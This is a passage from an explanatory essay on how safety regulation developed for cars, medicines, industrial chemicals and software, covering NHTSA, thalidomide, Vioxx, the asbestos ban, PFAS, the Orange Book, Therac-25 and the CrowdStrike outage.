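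This helped people who could point to a bad part, but most people who died in crashes were in cars that had no broken parts. Joan Claybrook, who led the federal road safety agency from 1977 to 1981, told PBS that the car industry blamed "the nut behind the wheel" and offered driver education as the remedy. Some courts took a similar view. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court ruled that a manufacturer did not have to design a car to protect people in a collision, because colliding was not its intended purpose. Another appeals court rejected this reasoning in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968) because manufacturers know that cars collide.

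By then researchers understood better how people were injured. Hugh De Haven, a former pilot, had survived a severe plane crash and wondered why other people died in milder ones. He studied people who had survived falls from great heights, and found that they could withstand enormous forces if their bodies stopped over a slightly longer distance and the force was well spread. William Haddon, a public health doctor, told De Haven's story in a 1970 paper for the American Association for Automotive Medicine, and presented it as a break with the belief that safety was only about preventing crashes.

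The physics is simple. Someone who stops evenly from speed v over a distance d undergoes a deceleration of

a = v² / (2d)

In a crash at 50 km/h, a driver whose chest stops within 5 centimetres against a hard steering column decelerates at about 200 times the acceleration of gravity. If a seat belt and a crumpling car body lengthen the stopping distance to 50 centimetres, the deceleration drops to about 20 times gravity. Engineers call the driver's impact with the inside of the car the "second collision", and designers can make it much less severe without knowing what caused the first.

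Haddon turned this idea into a method. As *A life course approach to injury prevention* explains, his matrix lists what could change in the person, the vehicle and the surroundings before, during and after the event that causes an injury. The driver is therefore only one of several places to intervene. Good brakes and speed limits help prevent a crash, seat belts and air bags protect people during it, and a fast ambulance helps them afterwards.

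The lawyer Ralph Nader brought the argument to the public in November 1965 with *Unsafe at Any Speed*. According to the Federal Highway Administration's history of the period, Nader blamed manufacturers for building cars that were unsafe both in the crash itself and in the second impact, when occupants hit the inside of the car. In 1966 Congress passed the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act*, whose definition of vehicle safety covers protection from unreasonable risk of accidents and of death or injury when accidents happen. Haddon became the first head of the new federal agency, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

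### Self-certification, recalls and type approval

Congress required each standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be stated in objective terms. Objective terms make self-certification workable, because the manufacturer and the government can run the same test and should get the same result. If a standard required only a "reasonably safe" steering column, the two sides would argue about what that meant.

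The Act also covered safety defects that no standard mentions. When a manufacturer or NHTSA finds one, the manufacturer must notify the owners, and since 1974 it has also had to fix the defect for free. This mattered for the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Early Pintos met the federal standards, which did not yet include a rear-impact test for cars. Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars in 1978, after NHTSA made an initial finding that the tanks were defective.

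Recalls also catch problems that take years to develop. The Japanese company Takata made air bag inflators with a propellant that degraded in heat and humidity. The inflators worked when new, but after some years in a hot climate they could burst and throw metal fragments at the driver. Carmakers have recalled about 67 million of them in the United States. A recall comes too late for the people whose injuries revealed the problem, and many owners ignore the notice or never receive it. But the manufacturer has to pay for the repair, which gives it a reason to look harder for defects before it releases the next model.

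European countries check cars earlier, through *type approval*. The manufacturer submits a representative vehicle and its documents to a national authority, which has the vehicle tested and must approve the type before sales begin. The authority also checks that the factory can keep making cars like the one it approved. Other European Union countries accept its decision. This process catches cars that don't meet a standard before the public buys them. It helps less with dangers the standard doesn't cover, and European manufacturers have to recall defective cars too. Comparing road deaths in Europe and America wouldn't show which system is better, because roads, speeds, drunk driving and distances driven also differ.

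### What the standards achieved

The long fall in the American road death rate looks like a success for the 1966 Act. FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) gives 5.50 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966, when 50,894 people died, and 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, with 36,640 deaths. At the 1966 rate, driving in 2025 would have killed about 183,000 people. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports a still lower rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

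But the rate had been falling for decades before the Act. It fell by 77% in the 45 years to 1966, from 24.08 in 1921, and by 80% in the next 45 years. On these figures alone, federal regulation hardly changed the trend. The rate had risen in the early 1960s, from 4.92 in 1961, and it might have stayed high without the Act, but these figures can't show whether it would have.

In the NHTSA report *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) estimates that these technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. The agency had compared death rates in vehicles built just before and just after manufacturers introduced each technology. Kahane then worked back through records of fatal crashes to estimate how many more people would have died without the equipment. In one example, 1,000 drivers die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Collapsible steering columns would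 have cut the deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts would have saved 42% of those drivers, leaving 510 deaths, and air bags would have cut the remainder by 25.3%, to about 381.

The total includes equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily or before a standard required it, so the regulations account for only part of it. Much of the equipment also did little until people used it. The sharpest improvement came between 1984 and 1988, when state laws got millions of people to fasten seat belts that had been in their cars for years.

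Kahane also separated the effect of safer vehicles from that of other changes. Deaths of car and light truck occupants per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Safer vehicles account for a 56% reduction in risk, and other changes, such as better roads, less drunk driving, better medicine and an older driving population, account for a 57% reduction. The two reductions multiply, leaving about 19% of the 1960 risk (0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19).

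### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers would offset much of the benefit of safer cars, because people who expect a crash to do them less harm may drive faster or pay less attention. He used data from the years before the Act to predict how many people would have died without it, and found that total deaths afterwards were about as high as predicted. The regulations seemed to have saved some people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths and more crashes that killed nobody.

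Drivers would have to change their behaviour a lot to cancel the whole benefit. If a belt cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 42%, a driver would need to have about 1.7 times (1/0.58) as many equally severe crashes to return to the original risk. Kahane's estimate can't rule that out, because it starts from the crashes that happened and doesn't account for whether safer equipment caused any of them. Any extra crashes would be counted under "everything else", a part of the risk that fell only modestly between 1983 and 2012, despite better emergency care and a smaller share of deaths from drunk driving. Kahane attributes the small size of that fall to changes in population and travel, but Peltzman's followers could reasonably attribute some of it to changes in drivers' behaviour.

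Later studies have mostly found a much smaller effect than Peltzman did. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found signs that drivers compensated, but not nearly enough to offset the lives saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat belt laws and found that higher belt use reduced deaths inside cars without a significant rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, who would have been at greater risk if belts had made drivers more reckless.

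The effect probably depends on whether drivers notice the safety device. Few people know whether their steering column would collapse in a crash, so it can hardly change how they drive. Antilock brakes are easier to notice. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers of cabs with antilock brakes braked harder and had about as many accidents as drivers of cabs without them. Kahane's list of life-saving technologies leaves out antilock brakes, although NHTSA had evaluated them. It includes electronic stability control, which uses some of the same hardware to prevent skidding and works without the driver doing anything.

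### The sequence and its exceptions

Boilers and cars went through similar stages. Companies sold the product, accidents became common, and the industry or the public mostly blamed the users. Then somebody counted the deaths and found a cause that designers could remove, and private bodies or governments made the remedy a standard. The pattern continues with newer equipment such as automatic emergency braking, which many new cars already had before NHTSA wrote a standard requiring it. Potter reports that the agency has given manufacturers two more years to comply, although it had estimated that the standard would eventually prevent 362 deaths.

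Electrical safety standards developed faster. Engineers had known how current heats a wire since the 1840s, before there was a public electricity supply, so they could set safe limits without waiting for a long series of fires. Fire insurers could also demand safer wiring, and they paid when it failed. Steamboat owners and carmakers bore much less of the cost of the deaths they caused.

Cars are the clearest case of knowledge going unused. Scientists didn't understand boilers when the first ones exploded, but the equation for a sudden stop was more than two centuries old when Nader wrote, and De Haven had published his work on falls in 1942. Carmakers lacked a sufficient reason to act on this knowledge. They could have made cars safer sooner, without another fifty thousand deaths a year. For medicines, governments eventually required evidence before sale instead of waiting for accidents.

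People could also learn from boiler explosions and car crashes because these were frequent enough to study, and each killed few enough people that society could carry on. Investigators could usually find the cause in the wreckage. The products also changed slowly, so the crack at Brockton was a useful warning about thousands of other boilers with the same seam. Car standards also relied on a licensed human driver for steering and judgement, which is no longer possible with self-driving cars. In the early 1990s, Leveson was already worried that engineers were putting computers in charge of systems so destructive that even a few accidents might be disastrous.

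## Why were medicines tested before sale when most chemicals were not?

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without finding out whether it was poisonous. That year, after a medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress began to require evidence of safety for every new drug before it went on sale. The United States never held industrial chemicals to the same standard. A 1976 law left about 62,000 older chemicals on the market untested, and most new ones still arrived with no safety data. Politics explains part of the difference, but medicines are also much easier to test.

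### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that doctors had used successfully as tablets and powder. In 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Its laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a few simple animal tests or a look through the medical journals would have shown that the mixture was poisonous.

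The company made 240 gallons of its "elixir". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered more than 234 gallons, so fewer than six gallons caused all the deaths. The agency had no power to seize a medicine for being deadly. It could act only because the word "elixir" implied that the mixture contained alcohol, which made the label false. A stronger drug bill had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's own history, and the deaths led Congress to pass it.

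Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't object within a set period, normally 60 days. In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept sending the application back. She worried early on about nerve damage, among other things, but nobody at the agency yet suspected that the drug could harm a fetus. Then doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide injured about 10,000 children worldwide, including 17 the FDA found in the United States, where Merrell had already handed out tablets in what it called trials. Kelsey was able to keep the drug off the market before anyone at the FDA knew it harmed fetuses, because the company had to supply evidence of safety.

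Congress responded in 1962 by passing another stalled bill. From then on the FDA had to approve each new drug before sale, and the manufacturer had to prove that the drug worked. This requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was a good sedative, but it led manufacturers to run larger controlled trials. Comparing treated with untreated patients can reveal side effects as well as benefits.

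### What the trials can detect

Manufacturers test a drug on cells and animals before they test it on people. The human trials usually have three phases before approval and sometimes a fourth afterwards. The number of people in a trial limits which side effects can show up. A trial of 3n people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 in n.

| Phase | Main purpose | Typical number of people | Rarest side effect likely to appear at least once |
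|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a tolerable dose | 20 to 100 | 1 in 33 (with 100 people) |
| 2 | Look for signs that the drug works, and for common side effects | Up to several hundred | 1 in 100 (with 300 people) |
| 3 | Compare the drug with a dummy pill or an existing treatment | 300 to 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 (with 3,000 people) |
| 4 | Study the drug after approval | Several thousand or more | 1 in 1,700 (with 5,000 people) |

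These figures are optimistic, because some people in a controlled trial don't get the new drug and a single case rarely proves anything. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains that the FDA has generally wanted at least two well-controlled trials before approval. But MDedge reports that most trials used to decide approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A side effect that takes two years to develop won't appear in a six-month trial of any size.

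Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured what these trials miss by following all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 (Healio, 2017). Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of the products had at least one serious safety action after approval. These were 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals. The first action came a median of 4.2 years after approval. In most cases the new information changed how doctors used a drug, and very few drugs turned out to be too dangerous to sell.

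The FDA grants "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. At most 12 of them (23%) later had a boxed warning, safety announcement or withdrawal. Including ordinary additions to the warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues left out, raises the share to 69%. These drugs and the ones Downing and colleagues studied were for different diseases and had different follow-up times, so comparing the figures can't show whether faster approval makes drugs less safe.

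### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Older arthritis drugs, such as naproxen, can cause stomach bleeding, and Merck had designed Vioxx to avoid this. VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, found that patients on Vioxx had roughly half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, but several times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen must be protecting the heart, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether naproxen was protecting the heart or Vioxx was harming it. Vioxx stayed on sale, and the FDA added information about the heart risk to its label in 2002.

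A Merck trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The trial gave 2,586 people either Vioxx or a dummy pill for up to three years. These events occurred in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the dummy pill, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 people per year. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

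A typical approval trial would not have detected this risk. If 500 people took Vioxx and 500 took a placebo for six months, those rates would produce about four events in the Vioxx group and about two in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet if a million people took the drug for a year, the same rates would produce about 7,200 extra events. Doctors were also unlikely to notice the extra events, because heart attacks are common among people old enough to have arthritis. Thalidomide, by contrast, caused limb defects that were otherwise so rare that a few alert doctors could identify the cause.

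Vioxx also shows how the burden of proof changes at approval. Doubt about a drug's safety keeps it off the market before approval, but similar doubt let Vioxx stay on sale for almost four years after the VIGOR results.

### The cost of waiting

Patients can also die because a good drug arrives late. Sam Peltzman, the economist who questioned car safety rules, argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and harmed patients more than they helped them. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, where many drugs arrived years earlier, and estimated that the heart drug practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then found that practolol could badly damage the eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general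 use. Wardell was still right about the wider class of drugs, since other beta-blockers prolonged the lives of heart attack survivors.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues published a more careful estimate in 2008. They studied a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. They estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 from drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. This is good evidence for reviewing drugs faster, but not for accepting weaker evidence from drug companies, because the fees mostly sped up review of the same kind of application. Review is also a small part of the wait for a new drug. The median review in Downing's sample took 311 days, while the trials before it usually take years.

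Nobody has a reliable total for the lives lost to delay, partly because the victims are hard to identify. The families of the children killed by the elixir knew the cause, but someone who dies two years before a drug arrives usually doesn't know it might have helped. People with AIDS in the late 1980s were an exception. They knew about the experimental drugs they couldn't get and protested outside the FDA, which created accelerated approval in 1992 partly in response.

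### Sixty-two thousand chemicals

Before 1976, chemicals generally reached the American market without any review, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The Toxic Substances Control Act of that year gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over industrial chemicals. The roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market when the EPA began its reviews could stay there without testing, but companies had to notify the agency at least 90 days before making a new one.

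The EPA could make a company test an old chemical only if it showed that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large quantities were reaching people or the environment. But without tests, the agency often had little evidence of risk. Stephenson (2009), in *Chemical Regulation*, told Congress that each testing rule took between two and ten years, and that in three decades the agency had required tests of only about 200 chemicals and restricted five.

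The rules for new chemicals weren't much stricter. Companies had to give the EPA any test results they had, but they didn't have to run any tests. About 85% of the notices they filed contained no health or safety data, so the EPA compared each new molecule with similar ones it knew more about. Voluntary testing could take a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the results might keep the product off the market.

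### The asbestos ban

Asbestos should have been easy to regulate. Rothschild (2023) recounts in *Unreasonable Risk* that evidence that it caused cancer in American workers began to appear in the 1930s, and that scientists broadly agreed by the 1960s that it did. The EPA started work on a rule in 1979 and banned most uses in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit struck down the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

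TSCA required the "least burdensome" rule that would reduce the risk enough. The EPA had compared a ban only with taking no further action, and the judges said it should have started with milder measures, such as labels and stricter workplace rules, and shown why each would fail. They also objected to the cost. By the agency's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128–227 million, or at least $43 million each. The ban as a whole looked far more reasonable than the pipe ban alone, since the EPA expected it to save 148 to 202 lives for $450–800 million, or $2–5 million each.

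Even those totals left out much of the benefit, because the EPA counted lives saved over only thirteen years and asbestos diseases often appear decades after exposure. The judges pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the agency had stopped counting. The EPA had described the later benefits without quantifying them, and the court refused to accept that unquantified benefits outweighed the measured costs.

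Many people in Congress and the EPA concluded that weighing costs against benefits had made the law unworkable. Rothschild disagrees, and argues from archival research that the EPA could have justified the asbestos ban on cost-benefit grounds with information it already had. Instead, the agency chose not to quantify many of the harms, and it spent years arguing with the White House budget office over whether another agency should handle asbestos. The ruling therefore showed less about cost-benefit analysis than people thought. It still discouraged the EPA, which did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the Act until Congress amended the law.

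### Replacing one hazard with another

The judges also objected, with good reason, that the EPA had refused to consider the dangers of what manufacturers would use instead of asbestos, even when the likely replacement was a known carcinogen. The court reasoned that a death counts the same whichever product causes it. One replacement was plastic pipe, and the agency had separately estimated that vinyl chloride from plants making the plastic might kill as many as twenty people a year. Brakes without asbestos might also work less well in older cars and cause more crashes.

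*Regrettable substitution* is the replacement of a banned or distrusted substance with a less studied one that does similar harm. For example, when parents became worried about bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that can imitate the hormone oestrogen, some manufacturers switched to the closely related bisphenol S, which turned out to have similar effects in laboratory tests. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose work Contemporary Thinkers summarises, used this risk to argue against banning slightly toxic substances with a long record of use. His argument is weaker when the old substance is very dangerous, and the risk is at least as good a reason to test replacements as it is to avoid bans.

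The most serious recent case involves PFAS, thousands of chemicals that manufacturers have used since the mid-twentieth century in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Many PFAS hardly break down in nature because their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong. In 2012 a panel of scientists who had studied people living near a West Virginia chemical plant reported probable links between one of these chemicals, PFOA, and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. The main American manufacturers had already agreed to phase out PFOA by 2015. One replacement, GenX, later turned up in drinking water in North Carolina, and in 2021 the EPA found that low doses harmed animals' livers.

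Stopping production doesn't end the exposure quickly. The amount of PFOA in a person's blood halves in roughly three years, so if someone took in no more of it, the share left after t years would be

2^(−t/3)

or about 10% after ten years. In practice people keep taking it in, because it remains in soil and water. In 1937 the FDA got back nearly 98% of the poisonous elixir by collecting bottles, but nobody can collect a chemical that is in rivers and in almost everyone's blood. Regulators can still make polluters pay for cleaning up the worst sites. A federal appeals court has upheld the EPA's decision to list the two most common PFAS as hazardous under the law that governs such clean-ups, Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules* reports.

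The old distinction between new and existing chemicals has hampered the EPA here too. In 2020 it restricted new uses of certain PFAS, then learned that the company Inhance had been producing some of them since 1983 as a by-product of treating plastic. The agency ordered Inhance to stop, but a court threw out the orders because a forty-year-old process is not "new", as Mondaq's *EPA Exceeds Statutory Authority In PFAS Fluorination Case* (2024) explains. To restrict an ongoing use, the EPA has to follow the slower procedure it used for asbestos.

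### The European rule and the American reform

The European Union took a different approach in 2006 with a law called REACH. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it and supply safety data, with more tests required at higher volumes. Without the data, the substance may not be sold. The law also covered chemicals already on the market, with deadlines spread over eleven years. Regulators have since found gaps in many of the files, and registration means only that a company has submitted data, not that anyone has judged the substance safe. Still, companies have to investigate the safety of their products before regulators have reason to suspect harm. REACH remains in force in 2026, alongside a separate British version, and *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (Bergeson & Campbell, 2026) advertises advice on complying with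 both.

Congress reformed TSCA in 2016. It dropped the "least burdensome" test, told the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, and made it easier for the agency to order tests. The EPA must also now decide on each new chemical before production starts. The agency has struggled with the extra work. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines since the reform.

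On 15 September 2026 the court that had rejected the asbestos ban struck down a rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers and many industrial processes. In 2020 the EPA had examined 53 uses of the solvent and found an unreasonable risk in 47. It later replaced those findings with a single judgement on the chemical as a whole, and in 2024 it phased out all but 13 uses. According to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026), the judges held that the Act requires a separate decision for each use. They also faulted the agency for assuming that workers wear no protective equipment and for giving too little thought to alternatives to a ban.

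In 2024 the EPA banned several uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American manufacturers could still use, 45 years after it began work on the first ban. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenges to the new ban in November 2026 because none of the groups suing had shown that the rule would injure them or their members. The ban therefore stands, but the judges didn't decide whether the EPA had the authority to issue it.

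Congress may loosen the law for new chemicals. A Senate draft from February 2026 would reduce the evidence manufacturers must provide and exempt some chemicals, including any even slightly less toxic than one already on sale. The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* reports that supporters told a hearing in March that slow reviews keep safer new chemicals out of the country and leave customers with the old ones. This is the chemical industry's version of the argument about drug delay, and it has some force, because a rule that is strict only about new products protects old ones from competition. Opponents replied that some chemicals would reach the market without any EPA review. By mid-November Congress had not passed a bill.

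### Why medicines were easier to test

A manufacturer seeking approval for a medicine names the disease it treats, the patients who should take it and the dose. Researchers can give that dose to one group and a dummy pill to another, then count deaths, heart attacks or days of pain. The solvent methylene chloride, by contrast, has at least 53 uses. People may breathe it in at work or at home, together with other chemicals and in amounts that nobody measures. Researchers also can't ethically give volunteers a suspected carcinogen for thirty years, so they have to rely on animal studies and the records of workers already exposed to it.

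Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take part, and patients accept some risk because they may get better. People who live near a chemical plant usually have no choice about their exposure and get no medical benefit from it. A patent also helps to pay for drug trials by letting the company charge a high price for several years, while many industrial chemicals are cheap and earn too little to cover much testing.

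Regulators approve drugs for particular uses. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict measures to prevent pregnancy among the patients taking it. Regulators don't control every use, however. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a disease it was never tested on, and patients take drugs in combinations that no trial has tested. Anyone who wants to license general-purpose AI models the way governments license medicines would first have to decide which uses to test.

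Older chemicals could still be tested, as REACH shows. After 1962 the FDA also had to review old products, which it had approved on safety alone, and over about two decades it judged roughly 1,000 of some 3,400 ineffective. Congress had given the FDA the power to demand evidence from the companies, whereas the EPA had to gather much of its own.

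## Why is software mostly repaired after release?

A drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell a new pill, but most software companies can release a program without permission and change it on millions of machines the next night. In the 1980s the American government tried to certify computer systems as secure before its agencies bought them, but companies changed their software faster than evaluators could examine it. Correcting software after release was also much cheaper, since an extra copy of a repaired program costs almost nothing. Most software licences also disclaim liability for faults, so software companies, like the early carmakers, have paid for little of the damage.

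### Certifying security in advance

By the 1970s people with different security clearances were sharing the same military computers, and the Department of Defense needed systems that would keep classified files from users who weren't allowed to see them. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces how the government moved from paying for research and building its own systems to evaluating commercial products. The department published its evaluation criteria, called the Orange Book after the colour of the cover, in 1983 and revised them in December 1985.

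The criteria had seven classes. To reach C2, a system had to identify each user and record what that user did. For B1, it also had to label users and files by sensitivity and enforce the labels. For A1, the highest class, the makers had to specify the design in formal mathematical terms and control every change to it throughout the system's life. Digital Equipment Corporation spent much of the 1980s on a system meant for A1, then cancelled it in 1990 because the company expected too few buyers.

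Evaluations often took years. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996 and received its C2 rating in December 1999, the same month it finished Windows 2000. The rating classes were also meant for standalone computers, as Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, and an earlier version of Windows NT earned its C2 rating only for machines with no network connection.

In the late 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries replaced their separate criteria with a shared standard, the *Common Criteria*. The maker states what its product protects and against which threats, and an independent laboratory checks those claims at one of seven levels of thoroughness. At level 1 the laboratory mostly tests the product against its documentation. At level 4 it also studies the detailed design and at least some of the source code, and looks for weaknesses that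 an attacker of modest skill could exploit. A higher level means more evidence for the maker's claims, but the claims may be modest. A level 4 evaluation commonly took a year or two. Windows 2000 reached level 4 in October 2002, when its successor, Windows XP, had already been on sale for a year.

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, so it lapses when the maker changes the software. This is reasonable because a fix can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse the new fault might be, as Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. The cautious approach is to treat the corrected program as a new program. Both schemes had shortcuts for minor changes, but customers still had to choose between the certified version and the version that fixed the latest known vulnerability. The American scheme later dropped the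 levels for most commercial products and adopted shorter lists of tests specific to each kind of product.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

In the 1990s, people who found security flaws often posted them on public mailing lists because companies tended to ignore private reports. Attackers read the lists too. The usual compromise is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows it time to write a fix and then publishes the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. Many companies also pay bounties for reports, which gives finders a reason not to sell the flaws to criminals.

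Since 1999 a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has given each known flaw a number, so that people can tell when they are discussing the same one. The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open to* (2026) quotes a count by the researcher Jerry Gamblin, in which the first 100,000 numbers took eighteen and a half years, while 2026 reached 100,000 in 322 days. The count depends on how hard people look for flaws, and AI has made looking much easier, so the faster growth doesn't show that software is getting worse.

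Attackers can gain time at every stage of a repair. The flaw may exist for years before anyone reports it, and an attacker who finds it first can use it until somebody notices. The maker must then confirm that the report is genuine. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), written by a member of the security team for the programming language PHP, explains that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before anyone gives a verdict. Next, the developers write a fix and check that it doesn't break other people's programs. They may send the fix in advance to companies that distribute the software, so that every customer can update on the same day, but each extra recipient could leak it.

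Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. Since 2003 Microsoft has released most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month so that administrators can plan for them. Attackers can plan for them too, and a fix that is ready at a random point in the month waits about two weeks on average.

Finally, customers have to install the fix, and many delay because they need to test it first or can't easily take their systems offline. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected at least 75,000 servers, most of them within ten minutes, through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier.

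### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Better testing would find more flaws before release, but some flaws would take an extraordinary amount of testing to find. In 1984 the IBM researcher Edward Adams published a study of faults in nine of the company's large software products. Such data are rare, but Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that IBM charged customers by how much they used their machines, so it could compare the reported faults with records of use.

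Adams sorted the faults by how long each would take, on average, to cause a problem on one machine. Littlewood reproduces the results. A fault that appears once in m years adds 1/m failures a year, so the share of failures that each group causes can be worked out from its share of the faults. For the first product, the figures are:

| Average time for one fault to appear | Share of faults | Share of failures |
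|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

In one product, fewer than 2% of the faults caused about two-thirds of the failures, while the rarest third of faults caused hardly any. The other eight products had a similar pattern.

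Customers find faults that testers had almost no chance of finding. A company that tests a program on ten machines for a year has about a 1 in 500 chance of meeting any particular fault from the rarest group. If a million customers then use the program, they will run into that fault about 200 times a year.

Testing also brings smaller and smaller gains, because the frequent faults turn up first. Littlewood describes a military-style command and control system that its developers corrected after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, to about 18 minutes.

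Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair comes from removing the few frequent faults early. Once software had been in use for a long time, a typical customer was better off waiting to fix a fault until it caused trouble, since each fix could introduce a new fault.

That advice is sensible for accidental failures but dangerous for security, because an attacker who works out which input triggers a 5,000-year fault can immediately send it to as many machines as they like. Customers therefore have to install fixes for security flaws they would never have met by chance, and accept the risk that a fix breaks something.

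### Software that can kill

Fixing software after release works poorly when the first failure can kill someone. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays, gave massive overdoses to six known patients in the United States and Canada. At least three of them died of their injuries. The machine's maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had left out the hardware interlocks that protected patients on earlier models and relied on software instead.

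One fault appeared only when an operator chose X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The machine could then fire a beam at X-ray strength with nothing in its path to weaken it. New operators rarely typed that fast. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but its interlocks prevented any harm.

The company tried to repair the machine too. After the second overdose, the company blamed a faulty switch, modified it and told users the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. A different software fault caused the last of them, so correcting the typing fault alone would not have prevented it. The company eventually added hardware that could stop the beam whatever the software did.

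The international standard IEC 61508, first completed in 2000, covers electronic safety systems in industries such as chemicals and machinery. It has four *safety integrity levels*, and at the strictest, a system that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate a relay's failure rate from records of similar relays. Software doesn't wear out, and it fails because of design mistakes that nobody has found yet. For software, the standard mainly sets requirements for how developers work, with more rigorous methods of design, review and testing at each higher level. Anyone who changes the software later must first analyse how the change affects safety.

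According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard still recommends statistical testing, most strongly at the highest level, but accepts that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. Grading the development process is a weak substitute for measuring reliability. Littlewood, writing about a comparable standard for aircraft software, argues that good practice is necessary but that nobody has shown it to be sufficient. Even with plenty of data on programs written in a particular way, engineers would know only their average reliability, and the next program might be worse. The Therac-25's hardware interlocks were better evidence of safety than a certificate for the programmers' methods would have been, because engineers could test the interlocks separately.

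### A repair that did the damage

Antivirus companies send out updates constantly because defences against old attacks may not stop new ones. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a small file describing suspicious behaviour to watch for. The file referred to 21 pieces of information, but the program reading it supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. The mismatch had caused no trouble before because earlier files had never made the program use the twenty-first item. The tool that checked new files also had a fault, so it approved this one.

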